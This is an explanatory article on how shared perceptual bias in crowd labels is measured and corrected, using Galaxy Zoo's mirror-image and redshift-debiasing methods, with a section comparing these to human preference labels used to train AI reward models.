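# Correcting shared perceptual bias in crowd labels: citizen science methods and human feedback for AI

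## Crowd labels and why averaging does not remove shared errors

A crowd label combines many people's judgements about one item. Astronomers use crowd labels to sort more images than a small team could look through, and AI developers pool human judgements in a similar way to teach their systems which answers people prefer. Combining judgements works very well when people make different mistakes, because these tend to cancel out when enough people have looked. But errors that nearly everyone makes about the same item remain, however many people look. Scientists running citizen science projects, in which volunteers from the general public do part of the research, encountered these shared errors early and developed several ways to measure and correct them. Whether those methods work as well for the human judgements used in AI is a newer question, and the answer is less settled.

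### Galaxy Zoo

Galaxy Zoo, which opened in July 2007, asked the public to look at pictures of galaxies and classify their shapes (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008, *Galaxy Zoo*). The Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed about a quarter of the sky, leaving astronomers with images of nearly 900,000 galaxies, too many to inspect one by one. They mainly wanted to know whether each galaxy was a spiral (a rotating disc, often with visible arms) or an elliptical (a smooth, rounded mass of stars). Researchers with large surveys usually relied on proxies such as colour, since most spirals are blue and most ellipticals are red, but sorting by colour misses the red spirals and blue ellipticals, which are some of the more interesting objects.

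The site was deliberately easy to join. Visitors read a short tutorial and could start once they had correctly sorted more than 11 of 15 test galaxies. The site then showed one randomly chosen galaxy at a time beside six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral (edge-on, or direction unclear), merger, and "star or don't know". Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) report in *Galaxy Zoo* that by late November 2007, 85,276 people had cast over 36 million votes on 893,212 galaxies. The team kept only one vote per person per galaxy, which left about 39 votes for each galaxy.

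Raddick, Bracey and colleagues (2013) surveyed Galaxy Zoo volunteers and analysed 10,992 responses from adults. About 82% of those who gave their gender were men, the mean age was 43, and the respondents lived in 118 countries or territories. Their main motive was to contribute to scientific research. Only about 6% of registered volunteers answered the main survey, so the results may describe the keenest volunteers.

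A second version, Galaxy Zoo 2, ran for 14 months from February 2009 and asked for much more detail about the bigger and brighter galaxies. It replaced the six buttons with a tree of 11 questions and 37 possible answers (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013). The first question was whether the galaxy looked smooth, had features or a disc, or was really a star or an image fault. Volunteers who answered "smooth" then said how round it was. Those who saw features said whether it could be a disc seen edge-on. If not, they said whether it had a bar across its centre and whether it had spiral arms, and if they saw arms, how tightly wound they were and how many there were. In all, 83,943 volunteers worked through the tree 16.3 million times, with a median of 44 passes per galaxy in the main sample.

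### From votes to labels

The basic measure from crowd labels is the vote fraction, the share of people who gave a particular answer about an item. One galaxy in the *Galaxy Zoo 1* catalogue (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2010) received 59 votes: 36 for elliptical, 2 for clockwise spiral, 9 for edge-on spiral, 9 for "star or don't know" and 3 for merger. Its elliptical vote fraction is 36/59, or 0.61, and its combined spiral fraction is 11/59, or 0.19. In a question tree, the denominator for "has a bar" includes only the people who reached the bar question, so if half of a galaxy's 44 volunteers called it smooth, at most 22 answered the question about its bar.

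Astronomers then use the fractions in one of two ways. They can keep them as they are, treating 0.61 as something like the probability that the galaxy belongs to the class, and average them over a population, an approach that Hart and colleagues (2016), in *Galaxy Zoo*, set beside the more traditional one of assigning each galaxy to a class. For the second approach somebody has to pick a threshold. If the largest share wins, the galaxy with 59 votes is an elliptical; if a class needs 80% of the vote, which was the team's usual rule for a "clean" sample, it is uncertain. The choice matters a great deal, as figures from Lintott and colleagues' 2010 release show:

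| Share of the vote required | Galaxies left unclassified | Galaxies misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share wins | 0% | 19% |
| 60% | 33% | 10% |
| 80% | 60% | 3% |
| 95% | 88% | 0% |

The last column estimates only how often volunteers mistake spirals for ellipticals because the galaxies are too faint or too far away for their arms to show. It leaves out any other error that volunteers share. Strict thresholds also change the mix of galaxies that remain, because people agree more readily that a galaxy is smooth than that it has arms, so a smaller share of spirals than of ellipticals meets the threshold.

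### Random error and shared bias

A vote fraction can be wrong in two ways. Random error differs from person to person: a moment's inattention, a slip of the mouse. Systematic error, or shared bias, pushes most people the same way. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, and that each estimate is off by a shared amount b plus a personal error with variance σ². If the personal errors are independent of one another, the expected squared error of the average is

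$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

This is a simple case of a more general expression that Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) derive for weighted averages in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*. Only the second term contains n. If the shared bias is 10 units and the personal spread is 30, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 32 units for one person, 11 for the average of 39 people, and 10 for the average of a million. The first 39 people provide nearly all the benefit of averaging, and the error that remains is mostly the shared bias.

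The average of a crowd's guesses can be far from the true value. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) cites three experiments in which the crowd's mean estimate was off by 16.5% for the number of candies in a jar, 1.8% for the length of a paper strip and 28.4% for the number of pages in a book. The paper uses these errors to argue against the common assumption that individual guesses are unbiased, although part of each could be random error that averaging did not remove.

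Averaging still helps. Under the formula above, an average never has a larger expected error than a randomly chosen member of the crowd, because both have the same b² and the average has less of the remaining error. Davis-Stober and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed a sports betting experiment in which the information given to participants had biased their predictions. The crowd's average was not particularly accurate, but it still did better than individual members. A crowd can therefore do better than an individual without being right, though it is easy to mistake evidence of the first for evidence of the second.

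The errors may not be independent either. Volunteers who never meet can still make correlated errors because they look at the same image, through the same website, after the same tutorial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes the general point that votes with common causes are statistically dependent even if they do not influence each other. If each person's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the variance of the average approaches ρσ² rather than zero as more people are added. This is largely the same problem as shared bias, because blur that biases the labels of any one galaxy also makes volunteers' errors correlated across thousands of galaxies.

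On yes-or-no questions, a shared bias can even make extra votes harmful. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 covers voters who are independent and equally likely to be right. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty if each voter's probability of being right is above one half, and falls towards zero if it is below. With 41 voters, close to the Galaxy Zoo number, the majority is right about 90% of the time when each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 26% of the time when each is right 45% of the time. With 401 voters, those figures become nearly 100% and about 2%.

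The worry is that volunteers, though usually right about galaxies in general, may be wrong more often than right about particular kinds. If people are right 60% of the time on nine images in ten, and 45% of the time on the tenth because something about that sort of image misleads them, a crowd of 41 gets about 84% of all images right, compared with 58.5% for a single person. A bigger crowd would bring overall accuracy closer to a limit of 90%, but it would also get more of the misleading images wrong. A scientist studying only those images (faint galaxies, say) would therefore get worse labels from the extra votes, even as overall accuracy improved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of this result, in which a very large group ends up about as reliable as the evidence its members share.

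### Preference labels and reward models

Most people who train AI systems on human judgement ask for a comparison rather than a class like "spiral". A preference label is a person's judgement of which of two AI outputs is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example in which two language models were asked who the president of South Africa was. One replied "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The person chose the second answer. Comparisons are popular because choosing the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

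Developers then use a large collection of preference labels to train a reward model, a model that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A, a one-point lead for A means about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. After that, it can score answers that no person has seen. In the last stage, the AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the system's earlier behaviour. Some newer methods, such as direct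 preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the AI system directly on the preference labels, so they still depend on the same human choices.

Galaxy Zoo has moved towards a similar arrangement. The Galaxy Zoo data page describes a catalogue of 8.67 million galaxies made by models trained on volunteers' votes. The models typically predict the share of volunteers choosing each answer to within 5 to 10 percentage points. Because this measures agreement with volunteers, a model can score well and still reproduce their errors, as a reward model can.

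In the Bradley-Terry formula, a shared bias would shift an answer's score. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has a confident tone that adds 0.4 to its score for nearly everyone. People will then prefer it about 60% of the time. Fitting the reward model pools comparisons across many pairs of answers, much as averaging pools votes, so a million comparisons will estimate that 60% very precisely. The reward model learns quality plus 0.4 for tone, and the labels contain no information that would separate the two.

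The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this among its open research problems. Human judges can introduce systematic error into a training signal through limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning or moral blind spots, and AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda covers how to design evaluation so that the trained system still produces good outputs. Two of the agenda's assumptions make the problem much like the astronomers'. First, each output has a ground truth quality, a correct answer that is knowable in principle even when the judge cannot see it. Second, the AI system knows more about the task than its judges do, as when it writes code and they cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The judges may then all miss the same flaw for the same reason, much as volunteers all miss the arms of a distant spiral galaxy.

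AISI's list of remedies to test includes pooling several raters' responses, weighted by their confidence. Based on the arithmetic above, pooling should reduce random error but do little about an error the raters share, unless the raters who avoid that error are also more confident.

The assumption that a correct label exists is more open to dispute for AI outputs than for galaxies. Whether a galaxy has arms is a matter of fact, but a preference between two poems may be a matter of taste, with no correct answer for the majority to miss. The comparison with astronomy is therefore closest for perceptual bias, meaning systematic error in what people notice rather than in what they value. Overlooking a false statement in an answer is a perceptual error, while preferring a warmer answer may not be an error.

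### Why disagreement does not reveal the bias

Shared bias leaves no trace in the votes. Suppose two galaxies each receive 39 votes, 33 of them for elliptical, but one is an elliptical and the other is a distant spiral whose arms are too blurred to see. Both have a vote fraction of 0.85 and pass the 80% threshold, and no statistic computed from those votes alone can distinguish them. In the formula, the spread of opinion among voters is evidence about σ², and adding the same b to every judgement does not change that spread.

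Land and colleagues' 80% rule guarantees at least a "five sigma" classification, which means that people pressing buttons at random would almost never produce such a majority. But they called these significances "purely statistical" and noted that human systematic error was hard to quantify. They had reason for caution, since their volunteers had reported more anticlockwise than clockwise spirals. Lintott and colleagues warned in the project's founding paper that "people can agree on a wrong classification", so giving more weight to volunteers who usually side with the majority does not remove shared errors either.

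To measure a shared bias, researchers need a stand-in for the truth that does not come from the votes. They have used a physical symmetry, a population that should not change with distance, simulated images, items with known answers, and small samples labelled by experts.

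## Mirror-image tests: the false excess of anticlockwise galaxies

Mirroring an image turns a clockwise spiral into an anticlockwise one. If volunteers are biased towards one direction, they will still favour it when the images are mirrored, whereas a real surplus will switch direction. The Galaxy Zoo team used mirrored images to test for this bias in the winter of 2007–08, after the votes had shown a surplus of anticlockwise spirals that, if real, would have contradicted a basic assumption of cosmology.

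### The surplus

Whether a spiral galaxy turns clockwise or anticlockwise depends on which side of it faces the Earth. Cosmologists assume that the universe has no preferred direction on the largest scales, so the two kinds should be about equally common. But in *Galaxy Zoo*, Land and colleagues counted 18,471 anticlockwise and 17,100 clockwise galaxies (astronomers call them S-wise and Z-wise) among those that reached the 80% threshold. If the two kinds were equally common, chance would typically produce a gap of about 190 in a sample of that size. The actual gap of 1,371 was more than seven times as large, a "seven sigma" result, and far too large to attribute to chance. At the stricter 95% threshold, there were 7,034 anticlockwise galaxies and 6,106 clockwise ones, an excess nearly twice as large proportionally.

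There were already reasons to suspect the labels. The surplus hardly changed with distance, although different physical processes dominate at different distances. Volunteers in general pressed the anticlockwise button more often, so a few careless or mischievous people could not have caused the surplus. Very few galaxies in the sample can have had the wrong direction, since that would have taken about 35 strangers all pressing the same wrong button. But a slight preference for anticlockwise could still distort the counts by letting more anticlockwise than clockwise galaxies reach the 80% threshold.

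### Showing the galaxies again in reverse

For the test, Land and colleagues chose 91,303 galaxies: all those that had passed the 95% threshold by early September 2007, plus a random 5% of the rest. They made a monochrome picture of each galaxy in its original orientation and two mirrored pictures, one flipped vertically and the other diagonally. From 28 November the website collected votes only on these pictures, and by 5 January each had received about 22 votes. The two kinds of mirrored picture gave effectively the same results, so the team pooled them.

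The site already had millions of votes on unmirrored pictures, but the team collected new ones because it had found that voting behaviour changed detectably from month to month, especially when a newsletter brought a rush of visitors. Comparing summer votes on the originals with December votes on the mirrored versions would have mixed the effect of the flip with the effect of the date. The unmirrored monochrome pictures provided votes gathered at the same time as those on the mirrored versions, so the two sets could be compared fairly.

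The monochrome pictures were not a perfect control, because the mirrored ones apparently kept their colour. The average elliptical share was 55.96% for the monochrome pictures and 55.02% for the mirrored ones, a gap that flipping can hardly explain. Colour seems to have mattered little for direction, though, since the two direction buttons together took 11.56% of the vote in one case and 11.59% in the other. Their average shares were as follows:

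| Pictures | Anticlockwise | Clockwise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original orientation | 6.032% | 5.525% | 0.507 points |
| Mirrored | 5.942% | 5.646% | 0.296 points |

With no bias, the second row would have shown clockwise ahead by about half a point. Anticlockwise stayed ahead. Suppose that the bias adds b points to the anticlockwise lead whichever way round the pictures are, and that the sky contains a true excess worth e points. In the mirrored pictures the truly anticlockwise galaxies look clockwise, so e changes sign and b does not:

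$$b + e = 0.507, \qquad b - e = 0.296$$

Adding the two equations and halving gives a bias b of about 0.40 points, and subtracting and halving gives a true excess e of about 0.11 points. Each measured difference has a statistical error of roughly 0.10 points. If those errors are independent, b and e are each uncertain by about 0.07 points, so the bias is well above zero and the true excess is within about 1.5 sigma of zero. The same galaxies appear in both rows, so the uncertainty on the true excess may be somewhat larger.

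As a share of all votes for a direction, 0.11 points is about 0.9%. Land and colleagues put an upper limit of 2.1% on the true excess, with 95% confidence, compared with 3.9% in the original counts. Most of the original excess therefore came from the volunteers or the website, but the test could not exclude a true excess of about 1%.

They also tried a stricter rule on a random sample, keeping only galaxies that reached the 80% threshold in both the original and the mirrored pictures. Each galaxy had to pass once with the bias in its favour and once with the bias against it, so neither direction had an advantage. In the original pictures, 923 anticlockwise and 839 clockwise galaxies reached the threshold, and in the mirrored pictures 905 and 864 did. The stricter rule left 739 anticlockwise and 739 clockwise galaxies. The anticlockwise surplus had gone, although the exact tie is partly luck,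 since chance would typically produce a gap of about 38 in a sample of that size.

To correct the full catalogue, the team lowered the threshold for clockwise galaxies from 80% to 78%, which brought the counts to 18,471 and 18,467. They described this as rather crude, because the bias might vary with a galaxy's distance, brightness or size. The correction also assumes that the true numbers are equal, so the corrected catalogue can't test whether they are. It can still show whether anticlockwise galaxies are more common in one part of the sky than in another, and the team found no sign that they are.

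### Which galaxies people call spiral

The mirror test measured the bias but did not show where in the voting it arose. Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, looked at how the other volunteers voted when some chose a direction. For each of 458,012 galaxies, they took the more popular direction and found the most popular of the other five answers. That answer was nearly always "elliptical" or "edge-on", and hardly ever the opposite direction, even for galaxies where only a small minority had seen a direction. People disagree about whether there are any arms to see, but almost never about which way the arms wind. In doubtful cases, they report arms slightly more often when the arms wind anticlockwise.

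Suppose two faint spirals are mirror images of each other. For the first, 82% of volunteers choose anticlockwise and the rest choose elliptical; for the second, 79% choose clockwise and the rest choose elliptical. No volunteer has mistaken a direction, but a sample that requires 80% agreement would include only the first galaxy. This selection bias can make the mix of galaxies in the final sample wrong even when every label is correct. A researcher who takes a list of spirals from Galaxy Zoo will therefore find too many anticlockwise ones, even after measuring their directions perfectly.

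Hayes and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing people with software one step at a time. To determine each galaxy's direction, they used SpArcFiRe, a program that traces segments of spiral arm, fits a curve to each and takes a vote in which longer arcs count for more. When they ran it on 29,250 clear spirals and their mirror images, the direction it gave reversed in all but five cases.

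Replacing people as judges of what counts as a spiral was harder, because a program trained on the volunteers' votes would normally learn their bias too. The researchers therefore built a selector that had no information about winding direction. They gave it colours, brightness profiles, measures of shape and those SpArcFiRe measurements that did not reveal the winding, altering some to remove the direction. For example, they kept the angle of the arms but dropped its sign, and they sorted arcs into "majority" and "minority" instead of clockwise and anticlockwise.

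To check whether these inputs revealed a spiral's direction, they trained 45 versions of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to guess it from the inputs alone, using 39,000 confidently classified spirals, half of each direction. Accuracy ranged from 49% to just over 51%, no better than chance. They then trained a model on the same inputs to predict the share of volunteers who would see a direction, whether clockwise or anticlockwise. Its typical error was 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice that of the best model in a public contest, but the contest winner had not tried to exclude the volunteers' bias.

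These are the counts for galaxies where the actual or predicted share of direction votes was above 0.5:

| Who picks the spirals | Who judges direction | Anticlockwise | Clockwise | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Volunteers | 25,625 | 24,572 | 4.7 sigma |
| Volunteers | SpArcFiRe | 25,417 | 24,780 | 2.8 sigma |
| Direction-blind selector | Volunteers | 19,829 | 19,743 | 0.4 sigma |
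| Direction-blind selector | SpArcFiRe | 19,800 | 19,772 | 0.1 sigma |

When software judged only the galaxies' direction, the anticlockwise surplus fell by about 40%, probably in part because a program's random mistakes reduce any surplus. When software chose which galaxies to count as spirals, nearly all of the surplus disappeared, even though volunteers still judged direction. The evidence is less clear at stricter cutoffs, where the samples are smaller. Two pairs of published counts at those cutoffs are identical except that the columns are swapped, which looks like a copying error.

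### The case for a real excess

Some researchers think that the universe has a preferred direction. In 2007 the physicist Michael Longo reported that, in a sample of about 2,800 Sloan galaxies, anticlockwise spirals were more common towards one part of the sky. He mirrored pictures at random to cancel any bias in the labels. Land and colleagues compared his labels with their own and found that the directions matched for 2,378 galaxies and conflicted for only 10.

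They disputed the statistics. A labelling bias would produce the same surplus across the whole sky, whereas an axis would mean more anticlockwise galaxies on one side and more clockwise galaxies on the other. The two are hard to distinguish in the Sloan survey because it covers only part of the sky. When the team fitted only an axis to Longo's data, its strength was about two sigma from zero. When they also allowed for an overall surplus, it was consistent with zero. Random mirroring may not have kept bias out of the overall count either, because Longo's sample contained galaxies that someone had already picked by eye as clear, and people may find anticlockwise galaxies clearer.

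Patel and Desmond (2024), in *No evidence for anisotropy in galaxy spin directions*, repeated the exercise on seven public catalogues. They accepted the published directions because they reasoned that a labelling bias is far more likely to create a false axis than to hide a true one. None showed a significant axis. A later catalogue of Longo's, with 15,158 galaxies, showed an axis at just over three sigma when they fitted the axis alone, but it disappeared when they also fitted the overall surplus.

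Lior Shamir of Kansas State University is the most persistent advocate of a real effect. In *Reproducible empirical evidence of cosmological-scale asymmetry in galaxy spin directions*, Shamir (2024) replied that Patel and Desmond's method misses even an asymmetry added to the data on purpose. He later cited a catalogue with 70,672 galaxies spinning one way and 69,180 the other. Chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 tries, yet Patel and Desmond's test for an axis found nothing significant. But that test checks whether the surplus varies across the sky. Their fit did detect the overall surplus in that catalogue, at 3.9 sigma, and they attributed surpluses of this kind to the labelling. They had also tried the method on 300 simulated catalogues containing a known axis, and it recovered the axis correctly. Shamir's objection therefore does little to support the claim of an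 axis, though some catalogues do contain a small overall surplus that needs explaining.

McAdam and Shamir (2023), in *Reanalysis of the spin direction distribution of Galaxy Zoo SDSS spiral galaxies*, make a better case for that overall surplus. They note that in the 2008 mirror test the anticlockwise share was 1.5% higher in the original pictures than in the reversed ones, while the clockwise share was about 2% lower. This is the same true excess of 0.11 points, calculated differently, and they accept that it is not significant by itself. They also object that Hayes and colleagues removed measurements correlated with direction, which could have erased a real signal. That objection seems mistaken, because a selector with no information about direction keeps clockwise and anticlockwise spirals at the same rate, so a real surplus would survive it.

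Their own count is harder to dismiss. They ran SpArcFiRe on Galaxy Zoo's pictures and chose the spirals with another program, Ganalyzer. They found 69,897 anticlockwise and 69,043 clockwise galaxies in the original pictures; in the mirrored ones, they found 69,180 and 70,743. Mirroring turned the anticlockwise surplus into a clockwise one, as it should if the surplus is real. The same arithmetic as before gives a true excess of about 0.9%, a little over three sigma, and a smaller bias in the program towards clockwise. The volunteers' mirror test also gave 0.9%, but the two tests used largely the same galaxies. The result does not flatly contradict the near-zero surplus that Hayes and colleagues found, which is uncertain by about half a percentage point. An excess of around 1% in the Sloan pictures therefore remains possible. Mirroring finished pictures cannot show whether that excess exists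 in the sky or was introduced by the telescope, the image processing or the choice of targets.

Other surveys offer little support. Shamir reported both an axis and an overall surplus in data from Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on a telescope in Hawaii. Stiskalek and Desmond (2024) reanalysed the same catalogue in *Symmetry in Hyper Suprime-Cam galaxy spin directions* and found a split of 49.9% to 50.1%. Their comparison favoured a model without an axis by at least about 40,000 to one, although the survey's patchy coverage makes it a weaker test for an axis than the other catalogues.

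Two recent papers report an excess of clockwise galaxies in images from the James Webb Space Telescope. Shamir (2024), in *Galaxy spin direction asymmetry in JWST deep fields*, counted 24 clockwise galaxies out of 34 in one small patch of sky. Shamir (2025), in *The distribution of galaxy rotation in JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey*, reported 158 clockwise and 105 anticlockwise. If both directions were equally likely, a clockwise lead at least that large would occur by chance about seven times in 10,000. He used Ganalyzer, a program that follows bright ridges outwards from a galaxy's centre and records which way they curve. When he flipped the whole field, the results reversed exactly, so the program does not favour either direction.

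That check rules out a bias in the labels, but it does not show that 263 galaxies in one small field represent the universe. Another Webb field had 21 anticlockwise galaxies and 19 clockwise. Shamir does not count this as evidence against his claim, because his earlier maps showed a surplus mainly towards the poles of the Milky Way, and that field lies elsewhere. He also suggests that galaxies rotating opposite to the Milky Way may look slightly brighter from Earth, so that telescopes detect more of them, which would explain the surplus without a cosmic axis. That would again be selection bias, but with a physical cause. He concedes, however, that the known effect is too small to produce so large a surplus.

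Work from 2026 is only indirectly relevant. *Cylindrical cosmological simulations with StePS* (2026) tested whether a universe that repeats along one direction would produce the Webb asymmetry, and found that such a universe does not naturally explain it. *Filament-Arm Node Systems (FANS)* (2026) measured the winding of the vast filaments along which galaxies gather, and found no preferred direction. On balance, the evidence is against a cosmic axis. Counts by other teams in new Webb fields would do more to settle the question than further argument over the old catalogues.

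### What a flip leaves open

A mirror test works when a change reverses the true answer but leaves the source of the bias unchanged. It can then prove that a bias exists and measure its size, even if nobody knows the right answer for any galaxy. Researchers use the same logic when they show a judge the same two AI answers in both orders.

The cause of the bias is unclear. Land and colleagues could not tell whether people failed to see clockwise arms or saw them and pressed the wrong button. The later finding that the extra votes came from "elliptical" and "edge-on" makes slips between the two direction buttons unlikely, but the cause could still be a quirk of human vision or an effect of the icons, the tutorial or the page layout. Land and colleagues mention an experiment in which people staring at an optical illusion saw it turn clockwise for longer than anticlockwise, but nobody has shown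 that the same quirk affects still pictures of galaxies. Swapping the two buttons for half the volunteers would at least have tested the effect of the layout.

Many biases also lack the symmetry that a mirror-image test needs. Volunteers will mistake a blurred, distant spiral for an elliptical however the image is flipped or rotated, and no flip or rotation can turn a spiral into an elliptical while keeping the blur.

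## Statistical correction for distance: using a population that should not change

Distant spirals look small and faint, so volunteers often mistake them for ellipticals. Astronomers have no sharper images of most of these galaxies to check the labels against, but they can compare populations of galaxies at different distances. If the true mix of spirals and ellipticals is the same near and far, any change in the mix that volunteers report must come from how well they could see the galaxies.

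Bamford, Nichol and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo*, used this idea to correct the project's first catalogue. They pointed out that a distant spiral can look like a "fuzzy blob". An experienced classifier may realise that such a picture is too poor to judge, but volunteers rarely chose "star or don't know". The website probably made the problem worse by showing every galaxy at a similar size without indicating how much detail the picture had lost.

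### Finding the bias without knowing any galaxy's type

Astronomers measure a galaxy's distance by its redshift, the stretching of its light as the universe expands. The mix of galaxies in a survey changes with distance, so a plot of the share of spirals against redshift would not be enough to show the bias. A survey detects faint galaxies only when they are nearby. Very luminous galaxies, which tend to be ellipticals, are rare, so a survey finds most of them in the much larger volume of space farther out. The share of ellipticals would therefore rise with distance even if volunteers made no mistakes.

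To compare similar galaxies at different distances, Bamford and colleagues sorted 565,798 galaxies into bins by physical size and luminosity (how much light a galaxy gives out, not how bright it looks). They then measured how the ratio of ellipticals to spirals in each bin changed with redshift. The true ratio should hardly change, because most of the galaxies have redshifts between 0.03 and 0.15, which spans only about 1.5 billion years, or roughly a tenth of the age of the universe. The argument also requires a similar mix of crowded and empty regions at each distance, since ellipticals are more common in crowded ones.

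The reported ratio did change. Among galaxies of typical luminosity or fainter, the elliptical share of the vote rose with redshift and the spiral share fell. Among the most luminous galaxies, the shares stayed fairly constant. This fits the explanation, because most of those galaxies are ellipticals and have no arms for blur to hide. The explanation fits less well near the greatest distance at which galaxies of a given luminosity appear in the survey, where the spiral share rose again. The team could not say why, but suggested that volunteers might have been allowing for the blur or mistaking noise for arms.

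### The first correction

The correction needs a baseline estimate of the true ratio for galaxies of each luminosity and size. For each bin, the team took the nearest redshift slice that contained at least 30 galaxies and assumed the volunteers' ratio there was accurate. They excluded slices where the galaxies were close to the survey's limits of brightness or sharpness, then fitted a smooth surface to the remaining ratios to reduce noise and fill gaps.

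The correction C for a given luminosity, size and redshift is the logarithm of the observed ratio minus the logarithm of the baseline ratio. The team applied it to each galaxy's own votes, where p<sub>el</sub> and p<sub>sp</sub> are the elliptical and spiral vote fractions:

$$\left(\frac{p_{el}}{p_{sp}}\right)_{\text{adjusted}} = \left(\frac{p_{el}}{p_{sp}}\right)_{\text{raw}} \Big/ \; 10^{\,C}$$

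Suppose that, for some kind of galaxy, volunteers report one elliptical per spiral nearby but two per spiral far away. C is then log 2, or about 0.30, and the correction halves the elliptical-to-spiral vote ratio for every distant galaxy in the bin. A galaxy with 60% of its votes for elliptical and 40% for spiral has a ratio of 1.5, which becomes 0.75. Its debiased vote fractions, which estimate the votes it would have received under good viewing conditions, are 43% elliptical and 57% spiral. The correction changes near-unanimous votes much less. A galaxy with 95% of its votes for elliptical drops only to 90%, and one with 100% does not change.

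After the correction, the ratio of ellipticals to spirals was roughly constant with redshift. This is weak evidence that the correction is right, since the method was designed to produce that result. Across a range of redshifts, the debiased votes also gave a consistent relationship between a galaxy's type and how crowded its surroundings are, which Willett and colleagues cite in support of the method. This is a better check because the correction did not use any information about surroundings.

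### Why matching the average was not enough

Galaxy Zoo 2 asked a tree of questions, some with many possible answers, so a single ratio of ellipticals to spirals no longer covered everything. Willett and colleagues calculated a separate correction for every pair of answers to a question. If f is the raw vote fraction for an answer and K<sub>ji</sub> is the factor that restores the nearby ratio between answers i and j, the debiased fraction for answer i is

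$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} K_{ji}\, f_j / f_i}$$

A question with two answers needs one such factor, and the question about odd features, which has seven answers, needs 21. Many bins contained too few galaxies to estimate every factor. The team used only bins with at least 20 galaxies and left a pair of answers uncorrected when it had too little data for that pair.

Hart and colleagues found two problems with the results. The first is that two sets of galaxies can have the same average vote fraction but very different votes. Suppose half the galaxies in a nearby group have 90% of their votes for "features" and the other half have 10%, while every galaxy in a distant group has 50%. Both groups average 50%, but a researcher who selects galaxies above an 80% threshold will take half of the nearby group and none of the distant one. The problem was milder in the real data. The corrected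 vote fractions of distant galaxies had about the right average, but too many were in the middle of the range and too few were near 0% or 100%.

The second problem was most serious for questions with several answers, such as the number of spiral arms. About 60% of votes on that question were for two arms, and only about 10% were for each larger number. Extra arms are harder to see, so distant galaxies with three or more arms tend to receive votes for one or two. The older correction did not remove this trend, and noise in the popular answer could easily hide changes in the rare ones.

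### Matching galaxies by rank

Hart and colleagues therefore corrected the whole distribution of votes. They worked down the question tree from the top, because the debiased answers to earlier questions determine which galaxies belong in later ones. To select galaxies for the arm question, for example, they multiplied the debiased fractions for "features", "not edge-on" and "spiral", and kept a galaxy only if the product was above 0.5 and more than five people had answered.

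For each answer, they divided the galaxies by size and luminosity into about 30 bins with roughly equal numbers, then cut each bin into redshift slices of at least 50 galaxies. They ranked the galaxies in each slice by vote fraction, then gave each distant galaxy the vote fraction of the galaxy at the same rank in its bin's lowest-redshift slice.

In the paper's worked example, the nearest slice covers redshifts from 0.030 to 0.036, and the distant one covers 0.079 to 0.080. One distant galaxy has a raw vote fraction of 0.18 for "features or disc", which is about 7 people out of 40. This is low, but it is higher than the vote fractions of about 80% of the galaxies in its slice. The galaxy that ranks above 80% of the others in the nearest slice has a vote fraction of 0.65, so the distant galaxy's debiased vote fraction is also 0.65, as if 26 of the 40 people had seen features.

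Matching by rank works for any shape of distribution and keeps the share of galaxies above any threshold about the same at every distance. But the slices are so coarse that galaxies at the near end still show more detail than those at the far end, and a single match for the whole slice cannot remove that trend. Hart and colleagues found that this led to over-correction, with too many distant galaxies given values close to 1. Thinner slices would reduce the trend, but each would contain fewer galaxies and so more noise.

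They also developed an alternative that replaces the slices with smooth curves. For each slice, they fitted a formula for the share of galaxies with a vote fraction of p or less:

$$f(p) = e^{\,k p^{c}}$$

They then modelled how k and c change with luminosity, size and redshift, so that every galaxy had a curve for its own redshift and another for redshift 0.03. The debiased value p′ is the point where the nearby curve reaches the same height as the galaxy's own curve does at p. It satisfies

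$$k_{0.03}\,(p')^{c_{0.03}} = k_z\, p^{c_z}$$

The curves avoid coarse slices but introduce errors wherever the formula fits badly. The team tried both methods and kept whichever made the distant votes more like those of a nearby reference sample.

The choice of correction made a large difference to the counts of spiral arms. These are the numbers of galaxies in a sample limited to the same range of luminosities at every distance:

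| Number of arms | Raw votes | Willett and colleagues' correction | Hart and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 563 | 670 | 926 |
| 2 | 9,044 | 10,073 | 11,157 |
| 3 | 1,778 | 2,158 | 3,552 |
| 4 | 615 | 751 | 1,162 |
| 5 or more | 554 | 645 | 1,160 |
| All spirals | 12,554 | 14,297 | 17,957 |

The new correction increased the number of spirals by 43% and doubled the number with three arms. The share with two arms fell from 72% to 62%. Earlier studies by specialists, using much smaller samples, had found that about 60% of nearby spirals have a two-armed "grand design" pattern. The categories are not identical, but the agreement with studies that did not rely on volunteers' votes is some evidence for the correction.

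### Testing the assumptions

The mirror test gave two measurements from which to work out the bias and the true excess, but the distance correction has only one. Let t(z) be the true share of spirals of a given luminosity and size at redshift z, let b(z) be the volunteers' bias, and let z₀ be the redshift of the nearest slice. The difference between the share that volunteers report at z and the share they report at z₀ is

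$$[\,t(z) - t(z_0)\,] + [\,b(z) - b(z_0)\,]$$

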